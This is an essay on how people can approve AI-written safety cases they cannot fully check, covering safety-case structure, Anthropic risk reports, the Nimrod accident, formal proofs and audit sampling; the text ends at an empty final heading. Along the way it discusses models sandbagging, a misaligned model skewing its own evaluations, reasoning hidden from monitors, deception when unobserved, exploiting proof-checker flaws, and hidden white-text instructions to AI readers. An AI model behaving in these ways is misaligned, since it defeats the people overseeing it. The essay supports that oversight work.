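# Approving AI-generated safety cases that humans cannot fully verify

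## What is being approved, and why it may be beyond checking

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide several times in each model's life whether to train it further, let their own staff use it, or release it to the public. The person who decides may work from a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Safety cases emerged in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules gave developers too little reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

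AI systems now run many of the tests behind safety cases, write much of the code and read much of the output. A human still has to approve or reject each case, but may be unable to check everything that decision depends on.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having an objective (the claim it must establish), arguments, evidence, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence, or a step in the argument.

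Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims it cannot help an untrained person make a certain toxin. The safety case might look like this.

| Part | In the toxin example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives an untrained person no meaningful help in making the toxin. |
| Scope | The model as sold to the public, with its present tools, for one year. |
| Argument | Untrained people fail at one difficult step. If people who have the model fail there as often as people who do not, the model gives no meaningful help. |
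| Evidence | Forty volunteers, half of them with the model, write out a procedure. Chemists mark each one for errors that would ruin the result. |
| Defeaters | The volunteers tried less hard than an attacker would. The model held back on purpose. Another route to the toxin avoids the difficult step. |

The defeaters affect different parts of the safety case. Half-hearted volunteers weaken the evidence, and a better trial would fix that. A second route to the toxin makes the argument fail even if the trial was perfect, so the developer has to test that route too or make a weaker claim.

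The gap between a safety case's evidence and its claim can be very large. In a sketch of a case for a current model, Buhl and colleagues set the line for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A trial with forty volunteers can't measure a probability that small, so the case has to use reasoning to get from the evidence to the claim, and the approver has to judge that reasoning.

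Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a real claim of this kind in February 2026, in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models on a suite of biology tasks, but in a trial of how much it improved people's work, it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made critical errors that led to unworkable protocols. Anthropic also gave a defeater, or reason to doubt its claim: it had only a limited understanding of the likely attackers and the capabilities that mattered to them, partly because access to information was restricted. An approver could not have resolved that doubt by marking every protocol again.

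### What the approver receives

A reviewer can check a safety argument by close reading alone, following each inference, asking whether the evidence is strong enough to support it, and looking for defeaters that the writer left out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that models might automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this claim about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant tests had saturated (the model scored too close to the top for them to register further gains). None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with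 the tools then available or soon expected, according to Anthropic, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools.

An evaluation suite, the set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, takes more work to review. The reviewer needs to read the test code, rerun the tests, read transcripts, and judge whether the set-up drew out everything the model can do. That last judgment matters a good deal. In one evaluation of Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (software around the model that helps it work) more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard scaffold.

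Errors can also come from settings that are not shown in any results table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, corrects such an error. Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, had labelled some runs in earlier cards "without thinking". The models had in fact reasoned before answering, because a default setting had changed, but readers of those cards would have seen nothing wrong in the numbers.

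An interpretability analysis is an account of what a model is doing, based on its internal activity instead of its outputs. The technology site All Things How describes one from the release of Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns they took to represent the model's awareness of being tested, and deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. To check this, a reviewer would need access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and tools to alter its activity. Even with that access, the reviewer would still need some reason to believe that the suppressed patterns represent awareness of testing and not something that merely accompanies it.

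### How much of the work AI already does

The available figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has audited them. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, mid-2026) reports the company's claim that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code. The August 2026 Risk Report puts Claude's share of merged code at a "large majority" (Benzinga, 2026) and adds that research is not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both figures for Claude's share cover all kinds of code, so they are only a loose guide to safety work. Staff impressions also deserve caution. When staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own, but Anthropic says those claims did not hold up on inspection (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*).

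Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the system meant to measure it. It thought the risk insignificant in this case, partly because it considered misaligned goals unlikely under its current training methods and partly because it had found no evidence of them in the model. The second reason is somewhat circular, since that finding comes from evaluations of the same model. Two months later, Anthropic listed altering the results of AI safety research among the harms that a model working inside an organisation might cause.

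Machines also read much of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for Mythos 5.1, and its experts reviewed hundreds by hand. If all of those came from the generated set, people read roughly one in a hundred. To test the honesty of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that such evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

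Anthropic also has AI review its safety documents. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. According to All Things How, the model pointed out that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure and that some questions remained open. Anthropic broadly agreed. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 each contain a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

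For the August Risk Report, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the review took 24 minutes. The review found the section candid overall but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether AI also drafts these documents.

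### Four reasons a case may resist checking

The most obvious obstacle is that there is already too much material to review. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, puts the August Risk Report at 186 pages, and the report draws on transcripts and code that no single approver could read before a release. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. In principle, more reviewers and more time would solve this, because a person can understand each item on its own.

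More time helps less when the approver lacks the expertise. A chief executive cannot assess a virology protocol, however long the deadline. The company can bring in a virologist, but the executive must then rely on the virologist's word. Approvals like this are also common today, and Anthropic expects them to spread to software. It warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and schedules stay tight.

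Sometimes the evidence for a claim exists but readers are not allowed to see it. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review, and readers of the review have to take that material on trust. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic called its staff interviews the most direct evidence it had on whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. According to The Next Web, the review that Mythos 5 wrote included a complaint that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents.

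Disclosure would solve those problems, but it would not help where the model's own reasoning is hidden. Developers monitor the text in which a model reasons before it answers, but some reasoning may not appear in that text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what the text contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

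The remaining reason is a forecast. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that the safety of far more capable systems may come to rest on arguments that humans cannot follow. Such arguments might use concepts foreign to human thought, or rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. The paper presents this as a possibility and gives no present example. If it happens, more time, training or disclosure will not help. Money and access can reduce most of the obstacles that approvers face today, so an approver who claims that a case is beyond human understanding should first have to show that it is not merely long, specialised or redacted.

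### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the overall safety assessment

A reviewer with time, expertise and full access can still get the answer wrong. To explain why, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus even though it is hard to write down exactly how they can tell. Reviewers go wrong on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers share the flaw, a second reviewer will tend to repeat the first one's mistake.

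In the toxin example, grading a procedure for errors that would ruin it is a nearly crisp task, but judging what forty volunteers reveal about a determined attacker is fuzzy, and nobody can run the real test to find out who judged well. Alignment assessments have the same problem. Developers cannot put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they measure proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about its alignment.

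Bowkis and colleagues use the history of science as evidence that experts can collectively misjudge such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Physics recovered because experiments could expose the error, but a dangerous model might be released before anyone corrects the mistake. The comparison shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, though the paper does not measure how often safety reviewers are wrong.

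At the early stage of automation that the paper describes, which resembles present practice, people still do most of the fuzzy work that a conclusion depends on, and AI agents do work that looks crisp but also requires judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the results and how to present them. The person who assembles the case inherits all of those choices, usually without seeing them. At a later stage, the authors expect agents to assemble the case as well, leaving humans roughly in the position of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

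The final product is what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. More broadly, the term covers any final judgement, from all the evidence, of how likely a model is to be safe, whether it takes the form of a safety case or one person's considered opinion. Anthropic called its pilot document on Claude Opus 4 a "risk report" because it was describing the level of risk it found, not arguing that it had met a level set in advance.

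The developer hopes for an assessment that shows low risk, but the assessment also has to be calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming should turn out to scheme. Nobody has enough such cases to check this. In practice, the assessment may come down to a choice of words. By September 2026, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low", having earlier rated it "very low". It explained the change by referring to its August Risk Report, which cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic's internal tests had not caught. How much a few incidents should count against tens of thousands of transcripts is a fuzzy question of the kind described above.

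The test results behind such a rating are also becoming less informative, so more of the conclusion rests on judgement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of an unreleased model, which the August Risk Report calls Model 2. Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

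### Verifying, approving and answering for a decision

Verifying a claim means examining it yourself and establishing that it is correct. Approving means letting the training, use or release go ahead, and being accountable means having to answer for that decision afterwards. Different people can do these things. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic ran the tests and a separate internal team criticised their findings, but the decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

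A chemist can verify the marking of the toxin trial and an engineer can verify the code, but it may still be that nobody has verified the claim that the model is safe, because that claim also depends on how the pieces fit together. The approver has to judge the whole case, and although they can attach conditions or ask for more tests, they must eventually decide whether to release the model. Accountability for that decision doesn't pass to whoever did the checking. Anthropic's executives had an additional and fairly perceptive reviewer when Mythos 5 reviewed the August Risk Report, but nobody can dismiss, fine or sue a model for missing something.

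## The view that no one should approve what they cannot check

Anyone responsible for a release should presumably understand what they are signing. On the strictest view, this means an approver should refuse any safety case they cannot check, even if it is correct. The argument for this view has five steps.

1. People are responsible for a decision only if they know what they are doing and have control over it.
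2. An approver has that knowledge and control only if they can tell a sound safety case from an unsound one.
3. For some cases that AI systems have written, no available approver can tell the difference.
4. Approving such a case puts a name on the decision without making the model any safer.
5. Approval exists to make releases safer and to make someone responsible for them. Where it can do neither, nobody should give it.

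This view starts from a conventional account of moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions: the person has enough control over the action, and they know enough about it for others to properly hold them to account.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. We blame a driver who was too drunk to control the car for the crash because they chose to drink. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin is also responsible for the result, although they couldn't know how it would land. An approver who knowingly signs a case they cannot follow is in much the same position. They are responsible for having gambled, which gives them one more reason not to sign.

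### What it takes to be in control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a machine must meet to remain under human control. The conditions were meant mainly for weapons and self-driving cars, but they also apply fairly well to approvals.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you would not have believed it if it had been false. For an approver, the equivalent test is whether they would have refused the case if it had been unsound.

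An approver's signature is evidence that a safety case is sound only to the extent that the approver signs sound cases more often than unsound ones. Suppose one safety case in ten is unsound. If the approver signs 95% of the sound cases and 95% of the unsound ones, one in ten of the approved cases will still be unsound. If the approver signs 95% of the sound cases but only 20% of the unsound ones, the unsound share of approved cases falls to just over 2%.

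An approver can also trust a safety case for the wrong reasons, such as its length and clear layout. An image classifier made a similar mistake in a well-known experiment. It told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome of the system's operations can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. This is more lenient than the strict view, because the person who understands doesn't have to be the person who signs. An executive who relies on a virologist can satisfy it, since the virologist understands the protocol. It is much harder to satisfy when an AI system designed the tests, ran them and wrote the argument, and no person followed the reasoning, because the people involved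 then understood only that they had delegated the work.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame when a highly automated system has an accident, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

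One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium in the core melted. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and the plant's designers had left out the water-level indicator.

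The law can create crumple zones too. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that rules such as the EU's AI Act require a human to oversee high-risk systems without making sure that a human can. He gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, and then asks a doctor to verify the results. If the law requires the check, the doctor breaks the law by using the tool. If the law requires only reasonable precautions, perhaps nobody was negligent, because no reasonable effort would have been enough. Htin would require developers to show that people can oversee their systems.

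Not all AI approvers fit this description. The operators at Three Mile Island could not redesign the control room during a shift, but a chief executive can decline to release a model. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, suggests asking whether the human could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". A chief executive has the authority but may lack the competence. A junior safety officer whose employer expects a signature by a set deadline may have neither, and is much closer to the people Elish had in mind.

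### The Nimrod safety case

Approval without understanding contributed to a fatal accident in the British military. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a very hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and the aircraft had a safety case that should have caught them.

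Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team produced the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

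BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not say how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable".

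In a passage that Pennington quotes, the review says that the officer who signed for the ministry "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing". Haddon-Cave later recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Few of the crew and engineers at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave's review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

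This is strong evidence that signing without understanding can make things worse, because each organisation took comfort from the others' involvement. But it doesn't show that the case was too hard for the approvers to check. They could have read the reports, and anyone who saw that 40% of the hazards were still open would have had an obvious reason to ask why. Many were also complacent and assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption.

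The summary singles out ten people for blame, identified by their posts, rather than one convenient operator. They include two senior figures who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation. A thorough inquiry can evidently trace responsibility up the chain, at least when humans hold every position in it.

### Arguments short enough to follow

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He complained that they had become too long, too repetitive and too hard to understand, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants padded them to justify invoices and add a "thud factor".

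Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people writing them would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He wanted the military to write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also said they should be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after his review.

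Britain's defence standard includes readability in its definition of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes as "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The text of Haddon-Cave's speech gives the middle word as "comprehensive", a different requirement that often conflicts with readability.

His advice suggests a workable rule for AI: approve only arguments that a competent person can follow from beginning to end. Some arguments would pass. The safety case for a small model that three employees use to sort files on a computer with no network connection might fit on a page. The rule would also encourage developers to build systems that allow simple arguments. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash during tests. An AI developer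 could similarly train a model in a way that limits what it can do with chemical or biological weapons, instead of relying on tests of the finished model.

A short safety case can still depend on a lot of material that the approver has not read. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, thought a safety case need only name the methods used and say where to find the details. That keeps the document readable, but somebody still has to check the details. Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about claims such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which refer the reader to a hazard log where the situation is much less clear-cut. Anyone can understand that claim, but it may be false. An AI system that summarises ten thousand transcripts on one page could easily make similar claims.

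Some systems also need long cases. Feakins and colleagues accept that a case may be long when it has to cover individual components as well as the whole system. The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it cannot do the harm in question. That argument becomes unavailable as models improve, as Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey for Opus 4.6 already suggests. The rule would therefore hold back the most capable models first, which people who hold the strict view may well regard as an advantage.

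### Proofs that a machine can check

People can accept work that no human could read if a computer can check every step. A proof assistant is a program that handles mathematical statements and proofs written in a formal language. It breaks each proof into tiny steps, and a small component called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. A human still has to read the statement being proved and trust the kernel, which can be short enough for experts to examine line by line. But they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is especially useful when the writer is an AI system that might be scheming.

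The Kepler conjecture shows what this can achieve. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres can fill no more than about 74% of space, which is the share they fill when stacked in a pyramid, as grocers stack oranges. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof was about 300 pages long and relied on about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

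Hales wanted more certainty than 99%, so he started a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. His team finished it in 2014, after more than a decade of work, and the published account has 22 authors. The proof still required some human trust, because the team used two proof assistants and transferred one result between them by hand. But a mathematician who doubts the theorem now has a short list of things to examine instead of the gigabytes of material the referees had.

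AI systems have made such proofs much quicker to write. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported. A mathematician can run the checker on a Lean proof and concentrate on whether the theorem stated in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. For the other manuscripts, a referee has to follow the argument, and referees are in limited supply. An approver who adopted this version of the strict view would accept the manuscripts with Lean proofs, after reading the statements, and set the rest aside, although many of those may be correct.

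### What a proof leaves unchecked

A formal proof establishes only the statement it proves, which may not be what people wanted to establish. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but it is much harder to write a complete statement of what it means for a model not to help someone make a toxin. For instance, a proof that the model never prints any of 500 listed chemical names would not rule out instructions that use nicknames.

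The statement also has to describe the world correctly. At Three Mile Island, engineers could in principle have proved that the pumps would always run when the water reading fell below a certain level. Even a flawless proof would not have helped, because the reading came from the wrong tank. Similarly, a proof that an AI model cannot send data out of its computer depends on a description of that computer. If the description leaves out a network connection, the model might still be able to send data through it.

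The checking software can fail as well. Programmers have found bugs in the kernels of proof assistants, and a proof can depend on an extra assumption that a hurried reader overlooks. These risks matter more when a capable AI system writes the proof, because it might deliberately look for such flaws to exploit. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker and listing every assumption it uses would address much of this risk, but neither step would reveal that the proof was of the wrong statement.

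Claims about a model's motives are the hardest to prove. A trained model is a very long list of numbers with rules for combining them, so in principle people can prove things about it mathematically. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and engineers could state the behaviour they wanted in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Today's language models are vastly larger, and scheming is harder to specify. To prove that a model isn't scheming, someone would first have to define scheming in terms of the model's weights or outputs, and researchers have no agreed definition of that kind. Someone would also have to judge whether the definition captured what people were worried about, which is a fuzzy task.

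Proof can still help with the parts of a case that people know how to specify. In the toxin example, a developer could prove that its software adds up the chemists' marks correctly and never assigns a volunteer to both groups. The approver could then stop worrying about those errors, but would still have to decide whether forty volunteers behave like a determined attacker.

### What refusal would cost

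An approver who may accept only short arguments and machine-checked proofs will have to refuse most cases for the most capable models. Refusal is the natural default when a safety case is unconvincing, but it has drawbacks, including some that reduce safety.

Refusing a new system usually means keeping the old one. Nimrod XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006 if its replacement had not been delayed, according to the executive summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training. If a developer's next model is harder to misuse than its present one, refusing to approve it leaves the public with the riskier model. Haddon-Cave severely criticised the Nimrod safety case, but he did not favour grounding the fleet when a coroner recommended it. He thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable.

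If a cautious developer refuses, it may also leave AI development to others that don't ask whether they can check their safety cases. People often ignore demanding rules or comply only on paper. Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6% of the digital health technologies used by NHS organisations were fully assured, although the NHS has safety standards for them. Applied consistently, the strict view would stop much more than AI, since hardly anyone who approves a new airliner or medicine has personally checked all the work behind it.

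How much these drawbacks matter depends on what could go wrong. Roughly, a release is worth approving if its benefits exceed the probability of disaster multiplied by the harm a disaster would do. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, the approver needs grounds for thinking the probability is below one in a million, and someone who can't follow the safety case will rarely have them. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, because the model is a coding assistant for internal use and the company can undo its mistakes, the probability only has to be below one in ten, which an approver could reasonably believe without understanding every test.

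## Spot-checking: what a sample can and cannot support

Financial auditors sign off a company's accounts without checking every transaction. A person approving an AI-generated safety case could work in much the same way, choosing a sample of the transcripts, calculations and experiments behind it, examining each item completely, and signing if the sample held up. On this view, a person may approve a case that is too long for anyone to read, as long as they have verified enough of it to draw a conclusion about the rest.

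### What auditors promise

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2315* lets auditors test only some of the items in an account and use the results to judge the whole account. Sampling is justified because checking everything usually costs more than the possible mistakes would. When it doesn't, the auditor has to examine all the data.

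When auditors sign off on accounts, they claim "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, not that the accounts are correct. PCAOB's *AS 1000* describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign.

A misstatement is material if it would matter to someone who relies on the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's test, which requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the fact significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Auditors turn this into a sum of money. They then set a lower sum, the tolerable misstatement, for each account, because small errors add up and some will escape notice. Suppose the tolerable misstatement for an account is $50,000. If an auditor checks every twentieth item and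 finds overstatements totaling $3,000, the estimate for the whole account is $60,000, which is above the limit.

An error in a safety case is material if correcting it could change the decision. A wrong mark that hides the only workable recipe for the toxin is material, but a misspelt name in a transcript is not.

Spot-checking is easier for auditors than for approvers of safety cases, because an error in a $200 invoice usually distorts the accounts by about $200, while an error in one line of test code can make ten thousand results worthless. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors cannot ordinarily design procedures to find misstatements that are material only for qualitative reasons, rather than because of their size. Many of the worst errors in a safety case are probably of this type.

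### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an approver picks n items at random from a large collection and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction p of the collection is flawed, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The approver wants to know how large p could be without making a clean sample very surprising. By convention, "very surprising" means a chance of 5%, so the limit is the value of p for which

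(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can say only that its true rate is probably below 1%.

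The formula assumes that the approver notices every flaw in the items they examine. This is optimistic, and the PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. The catch rate, c, is the chance that a reviewer who examines a flawed item notices the flaw. A randomly chosen item then leads to a discovery with probability p × c instead of p, and the limit becomes

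p ≈ 3/(n × c)

Vets face the same problem when they need to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease and the test sometimes misses it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of detecting at least one infected animal as 1 − (1 − p × Se)ⁿ, where n is the number of animals tested, Se is the test's sensitivity, or catch rate, and p is the lowest infection rate vets want to be able to detect, which they choose in advance. An approver can use the same formula to plan a sample. If 1% of items contain errors and the catch rate is 40%, checking 300 items gives only a 70% chance of detecting at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 750 items.

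Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 items for a safety case, and the approver examines 300 at random and finds no faults.

| | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on flawed items | 1% (100 items) | 2.5% (250 items) |
| Chance that the sample includes a single fatal flaw | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that the approver catches that flaw | 3% | 1.2% |

The upper limit is useful if each error does little harm. A conclusion that would still hold with 500 wrong grades is fairly safe when there are probably no more than 250. But if a single flaw would make the case fail, the approver will almost always see a clean sample whether or not the flaw exists. If an approver with a 40% catch rate initially puts the chance of such a flaw at 10%, checking 300 items and finding no flaw should lower that estimate only to 9.9%.

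Checking more items helps only up to a point. An approver with a catch rate of 40% would miss the fatal flaw 60% of the time even after examining all 10,000 items.

If a sample of 300 items contains one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%, assuming the check catches every error. The approver also needs to find out what caused the error. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the audit sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, suggests looking for a feature that several errors share, such as location or time period, and then checking every item with that feature. Auditors may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work to confirm that it is one. Similarly, a developer who finds a corrupted transcript should find out what corrupted it before throwing it away.

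### Choosing the items

The approver can raise the chance of catching a fatal flaw well above 1.2% by concentrating on the items that matter most. If the conclusion depends directly on 200 of the 10,000 items, the approver could examine all 200 and draw the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,800. The approver would then have a 40% chance of finding a fatal flaw among the 200. But the smaller random sample would support only a weaker limit on the rest, of which up to 7.5% might be flawed.

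Auditors make the same trade-off. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item too important to leave to sampling, such as one where a single error could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They can also divide an account into groups and sample the larger items more heavily, but the FRC lets them apply each group's results only to that group.

Someone has to decide which 200 items matter. The AI system that wrote the case could list them, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the approver would then be trusting its judgement about what is important. It would be safer for the approver to work backwards from the conclusion and ask of each result whether they would still sign if it were false. The random sample from the remaining items also gives them some chance of noticing that an important item is missing from the list.

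The developer should freeze the files before the approver draws a sample, and the approver should choose the items with random numbers that nobody could have predicted. If an AI system knew in advance which items a person would read, it could take more care over those than over the others. Even a deceptive AI system could not arrange for its errors to fall outside a sample drawn this way, though it could still try to make them hard to recognise.

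Freezing the files also ties the approval to a particular version. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found fabricated legal citations in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected one. A developer could avoid this mistake by recording a fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

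### Examining them properly

A full examination should start from the raw data instead of the report. For the toxin trial, another chemist would mark the volunteers' original procedures without seeing the earlier marks, and the approver's staff would recalculate the results. For an automated experiment, an engineer would rerun the code on a clean machine and compare the output with the published figures.

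In another of Hopkins' cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies, which they probably would not have noticed by rereading the AI-generated version.

Reviewers should also open transcripts in the form the AI grader received, because a transcript that looks ordinary to a person could contain hidden instructions to the grader. A litigant in Connecticut used white text on a white background in his court filings to tell any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter.

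### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

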